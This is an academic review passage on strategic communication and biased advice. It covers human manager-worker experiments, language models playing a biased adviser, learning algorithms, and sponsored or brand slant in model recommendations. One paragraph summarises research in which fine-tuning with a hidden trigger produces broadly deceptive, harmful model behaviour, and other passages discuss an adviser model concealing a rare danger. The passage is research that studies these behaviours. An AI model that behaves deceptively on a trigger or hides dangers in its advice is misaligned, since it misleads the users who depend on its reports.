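Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a game in which a manager's and a worker's interests conflict in only one of four states. The manager chooses project A, B or C, but only the worker knows the state. In three of the states, both want the same project, which differs from state to state. In the fourth, the manager earns 120 from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earns 10 from A, 80 from B and 120 from C. Before the manager chooses, the worker can send a message or say nothing. Depending on the session, the message either claims that a certain state holds or recommends a project. The conflict state had a probability of 0.25, 0.4 or 0.6. The 466 participants played 20 rounds, and the figures below come from the last ten.

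Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or withheld advice in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on how common the conflict state was. When the conflict state had a probability of 0.25, 54 per cent of the messages sent in it pointed to C, the worker's favourite, and 43 per cent pointed to B, the compromise.

When the conflict state has probability 0.6, the theory predicts that the workers' messages convey nothing, even about the other states, and that the manager always chooses A. The workers still told the truth in the other states, but managers trusted them less as the conflict state became more likely. After a message pointing to B, managers chose A instead 2 per cent of the time when the conflict state had probability 0.25, 9 per cent at 0.4 and 38 per cent at 0.6. Managers could not tell honest messages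 from the lies told in the conflict state, so the lies also hurt honest workers. At 0.6, managers earned less than they would have by choosing A every time.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers take messages at face value, which gives even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages informative. The evidence for this is indirect. In a separate task, they measured each worker's dislike of lying and each manager's credulity, but neither measure strongly predicted behavior in the game.

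The lowest conflict probability in the experiment was 0.25, far above one in 1,000 and just above the theoretical threshold for this game of 10/43, or about 0.23. Below that threshold, the manager does best to choose C whenever the message points to C, so a worker in the conflict state gets 120 every time and the manager gets 10. Workers were least candid when the conflict was rarest (2 per cent, against 7 and 12). This fits the danger example, but three data points from two separate waves of sessions are thin evidence. An experiment of this kind could hardly study a one-in-1,000 state, because a subject who plays 20 rounds would meet it 0.02 times on average.

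When managers could choose between asking for advice and delegating, they kept the decision 63 to 71 per cent of the time. When they delegated, they could forbid some projects. In rounds where they had to delegate, they allowed 2.6 projects on average when the conflict was rarest and 1.7 when it was most common, which is consistent with the theory of restricted delegation.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, tested a bias that grows with distance from normal. In their experiment, 238 students in Mexico City played managers and coordinators in the company model of Alonso and colleagues. Each manager saw a number between −1 and 1 and sent a number to the other manager or to a coordinator. The listeners then made decisions and guessed the hidden numbers for money. The squared error of their guesses, divided by the squared error with no communication,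 measures what they failed to learn. The predictions in the table come from the formula k/(3 + 4k) given earlier.

| Who hears the report | Need for coordination | Predicted share left unknown | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other manager | Low | 21% | 43% |
| The other manager | High | 16% | 22% |
| A coordinator | Low | 6% | 18% |
| A coordinator | High | 13% | 40% |

Listeners learned less than the most informative equilibrium allows in all four conditions. The gap is statistically significant only in the first condition, and each condition had three or four sessions. Evdokimov and Garfagnini describe the communication as close to optimal. They attribute 94 per cent of the participants' avoidable losses to the way decision-makers used what they heard, and 6 per cent to miscommunication.

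This does not necessarily contradict Cai and Wang. A guess can be wrong because the message was vague or because the listener misread it, and the measure counts both kinds of error. If managers exaggerated by a consistent amount and listeners failed to subtract it, the messages would contain more information than the accuracy of the guesses suggests.

### Language models with an assigned bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message with no explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The prompt was neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed accuracy and honesty. Each combination used the same 200 random states. With later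 additions, the study includes 39,569 calls.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues originally planned to use four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They left Llama out of the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16 per cent of its calls.

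To measure how informative the messages were, they split the range of states into 20 equal bins and calculated the share of uncertainty about the bin that a message removes. Full revelation scores 1 and babbling scores 0.

| Bias | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
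| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still carried about 4.5 times as much information as messages in equilibrium. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

The models reported the state plus their bias instead of using cells. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. An adviser who expects the receiver to believe the message would do the same, and people in laboratory experiments exaggerate in a similar way. The exaggeration gains the model nothing here because the receiver is a statistical procedure fitted to past pairs of messages and states. It estimates the constant offset and subtracts it, so the action equals the true state and the adviser misses its ideal by the bias, b.

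At a bias of 0.04, the adviser's expected loss is 0.0016 if the receiver learns the state and 0.0148 in the four-cell equilibrium, so the models would have done worse by playing the equilibrium. Their transparent reports therefore can't show whether they were being honest or just doing well against this receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser.

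Some models can produce the equilibrium. In a further test, the prompt gave the number of cells in the most informative equilibrium but not their boundaries. A control prompt gave a number that was higher by two, which no equilibrium allows. The table shows how often a message named a correct cell containing the state.

| Model | Told the right number | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
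| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without extended reasoning | about 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that sometimes ignored the impossible number and gave the true partition, which suggests that it was calculating. GPT-5.5 mostly answered the impossible prompt with bare labels such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the correct cells in the other condition, or it may produce a partition for any number it receives. The formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so recall is another possible explanation. The hint raised the models' own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

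The first version of the analysis got this result backwards. Its receiver took the first number in each message and related it to the state through one straight line. That works for a bare "0.0592", but it put "Interval 7" and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 on the same scale, as 7 and 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven-cell partition to six decimal places in 80 per cent of its messages, yet the analysis scored it as a two-cell adviser with information of 0.17. Decoding each kind of message separately raised the score to 0.54. The method for counting cells was also faulty and could never find more than two. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected both faults and added a check, used in the table above, that reads the stated interval directly from the text without a fitted model.

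The receiver's task was easy in one respect, because the bias was the same in every state. An adviser who reports the state plus its bias is reporting its own ideal action. Even if the bias varies, a receiver who knows the bias function can often work backwards from the report to the state. For example, if the bias is 0.01 + 0.1θ, a report of 0.56 can only come from the state 0.5. This fails in the danger example, because the adviser's ideal action is 0 both in the danger and in the lowest ordinary state. A receiver who had fitted a line to ordinary cases would find no offset and would take a report of 0 literally. A receiver who knew the adviser's rule could do much better, because ordinary states are almost never exactly 0, so a report of exactly 0 would almost certainly mean danger. An experiment with a constant bias can't test whether a model would follow the rule there or hide the danger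 by reporting a plausible low number.

### Advisers that learn from the results of their advice

The models in the benchmark had finished training before anyone assigned them a bias. An adviser can also learn what to say from the effects of its advice, as when a rental platform adjusts the prices it suggests to hosts based on what the hosts do. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analyse an adviser that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally sends a random one. The receiver knows the algorithm's current pattern of messages and always responds optimally.

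When interests agree, the algorithm learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling, because any accidental link between a message and a state is rewarded and grows stronger. In simulations with 21 states, it reached at least 98 per cent of the gain from full revelation but never all of it, partly because of the random messages. These make the receiver a little cautious about every report, so the algorithm exaggerates to compensate, and the most extreme states end up sharing messages. Advice can therefore become vague at the extremes even without a conflict of interest.

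Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles on any equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model if the adviser wants a higher action than the decision-maker does and the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the high states shared one or more stable messages. The messages for lower states kept changing, as the adviser in each state learned to use the message of the state above. At any given moment those messages still came close to fully revealing the state, and both parties did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

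This depends on the receiver keeping up with every change in the language. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would be less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the algorithm. Someone using a model that its developer keeps retraining could well be in that position.

Their states are also equally likely, and the bias is constant. The algorithm updates its estimates for a state only when that state occurs. If a state arises once in 1,000 rounds and there are 21 possible messages, the algorithm needs at least about 21,000 rounds to try each message there once. Until then, its advice in that state depends mostly on how it started and little on its incentives.

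### Whether a trained model's slant is one number

A model also brings its own biases to a task. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor's lead of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings was enough to end this dominance.

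A small constant bias can look as if it depends heavily on the situation, because it can shift a model's choices completely in one case and not at all in another. If a model treats a famous name as equal to, say, 0.08 extra stars, it will choose the famous brand in every tie but never when a rival leads by 0.1 stars. How often a model favours one side is a poor measure of bias, because it depends on how close the alternatives are. A better measure is how much better a rival has to be before the model switches. Chu and Hou use this kind of measure for another effect, and report that marketing language that appeals to authority, including invented clinical evidence, helped a brand as much as about 0.17 extra rating points. The three models responded to it differently, so a figure for one model may not hold for another.

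Sponsored recommendations create a conflict of interest closer to the one in the theory. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on such recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or so) to the user's prompt removed the sponsor's effect on every model. This remedy does not apply when the sponsored product is harmful, which is the case that matters most to the user. In the other cases, the same model with the same sponsor may or may not slant its advice, depending on how the user asks. A simple request was enough to remove the slant, which suggests that the models, unlike the adviser in the danger example, were not acting to protect the sponsor's interest.

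Measuring such a slant requires a baseline, because a model might recommend a sponsored product on its merits. In the 2026 study *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a model searches a catalogue for books, and the software randomly marks one of the five results as sponsored. Any systematic difference between the descriptions of sponsored and other books must then come from the label. The study codes each book's description separately because a model can praise the sponsored book and play down its rivals in the same reply, and a single score for the whole reply could miss one of these.

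Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, can make a much larger change in behaviour depend on a single cue. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. In a variant, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger, and those models misbehaved broadly only when the trigger was present. Averaging their behaviour over prompts without the trigger would not have revealed the difference. This is the closest experimental counterpart to the adviser who conceals one rare case, except that the researchers induced the behaviour deliberately. The experiment shows that training can produce such a model, but not how often ordinary training does.

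Most of this evidence concerns shopping. A model's slant towards famous skincare brands doesn't show how much it would slant advice about a political dispute, its developer's products or a plan to replace it. To compare these settings, researchers would need to test one model in all of them, randomise the interest at stake in each, and measure the slant on one scale.

### Objective or summary

In cheap-talk theory the bias comes from what the adviser wants, and there are good reasons to doubt that a language model wants anything stable enough to produce one. In the benchmark the models adopted whichever bias the prompt gave them. When told the number of cells, they followed the hint even though it lowered their own payoff. An adviser who cared about a sponsor's sale would not stop pursuing it because the user asked for a different layout. On this view, a bias function fitted to a model only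 summarises how it behaved under certain prompts.

A receiver may not need to know why a sender misreports. To interpret a report, the receiver has to know how often it accompanies each state, and Bayes' rule works the same way whatever the reason for the pattern. The statistical receiver in the benchmark recovered the state almost exactly without any theory of the models' motives. Someone who knows from experience that a model overstates by 0.04 can subtract 0.04 whether or not the exaggeration is intentional.

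Whether an adviser's slant is a habit or serves a goal matters once the receiver changes something. The predictions about cells assume an adviser who picks the best message given the receiver's reaction. Without such an adviser, there is no reason to expect low reports to be precise, or vagueness in one range to spread to another. Threatening to stop listening, paying for honesty and setting two opposed advisers against each other all work by changing what an adviser stands to gain. If a model's slant is only a habit, these remedies may do nothing, while a change in wording may remove the slant. If the model does pursue a goal, the remedies may work and a change in wording may not.

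Concealment is also worse if the model has an objective, because an adviser who wants the danger ignored picks whichever report best hides it. A model that is merely unreliable about rare cases will sometimes give an obviously odd answer, which the receiver may notice.

The model's training should affect which description fits better. Calvano and colleagues' algorithm has no goal beyond its table of estimated payoffs, yet it learns from rewards alone to exaggerate in the direction of its bias. A model rewarded in training for sales or engagement could acquire the same tendency. The summary is enough for a receiver who deals with a fixed model on familiar questions, but it is a weak basis for predicting how the model will act under new incentives or in a new kind of case.

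### What an average slant predicts

The following figures are original calculations. Suppose each of two models always reports the state plus a bias that averages 0.02. The first model's bias is 0.02 in every context, while the second's is 0.4 in one context in 20 and zero in the rest. The receiver knows only the average bias and subtracts 0.02 from every report.

| | First model | Second model |
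|---|---|---|
| Receiver's expected loss in ordinary contexts | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Receiver's expected loss in the exceptional context | – | 0.144 |
| Average over all contexts | 0 | 0.0076 |

With the second model, the receiver's average loss is still about a tenth of the 0.083 it would be without advice. In the exceptional context the loss is 0.144, so the receiver would have done better to ignore the model.

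An average slant predicts the average slant in new cases of the same kind and in the same proportions, but not the slant in any one case. For that, the receiver also needs to know how much the slant varies across contexts. Averaging over states can mislead in the same way. Kawamura's overconfident expert overstates high signals and understates low ones, yet has an average bias of exactly zero.

Testing a model in more contexts helps only if they include the ones in which it slants its advice. Similarly, an adviser's honesty in ordinary cases does not show how they would report a danger.
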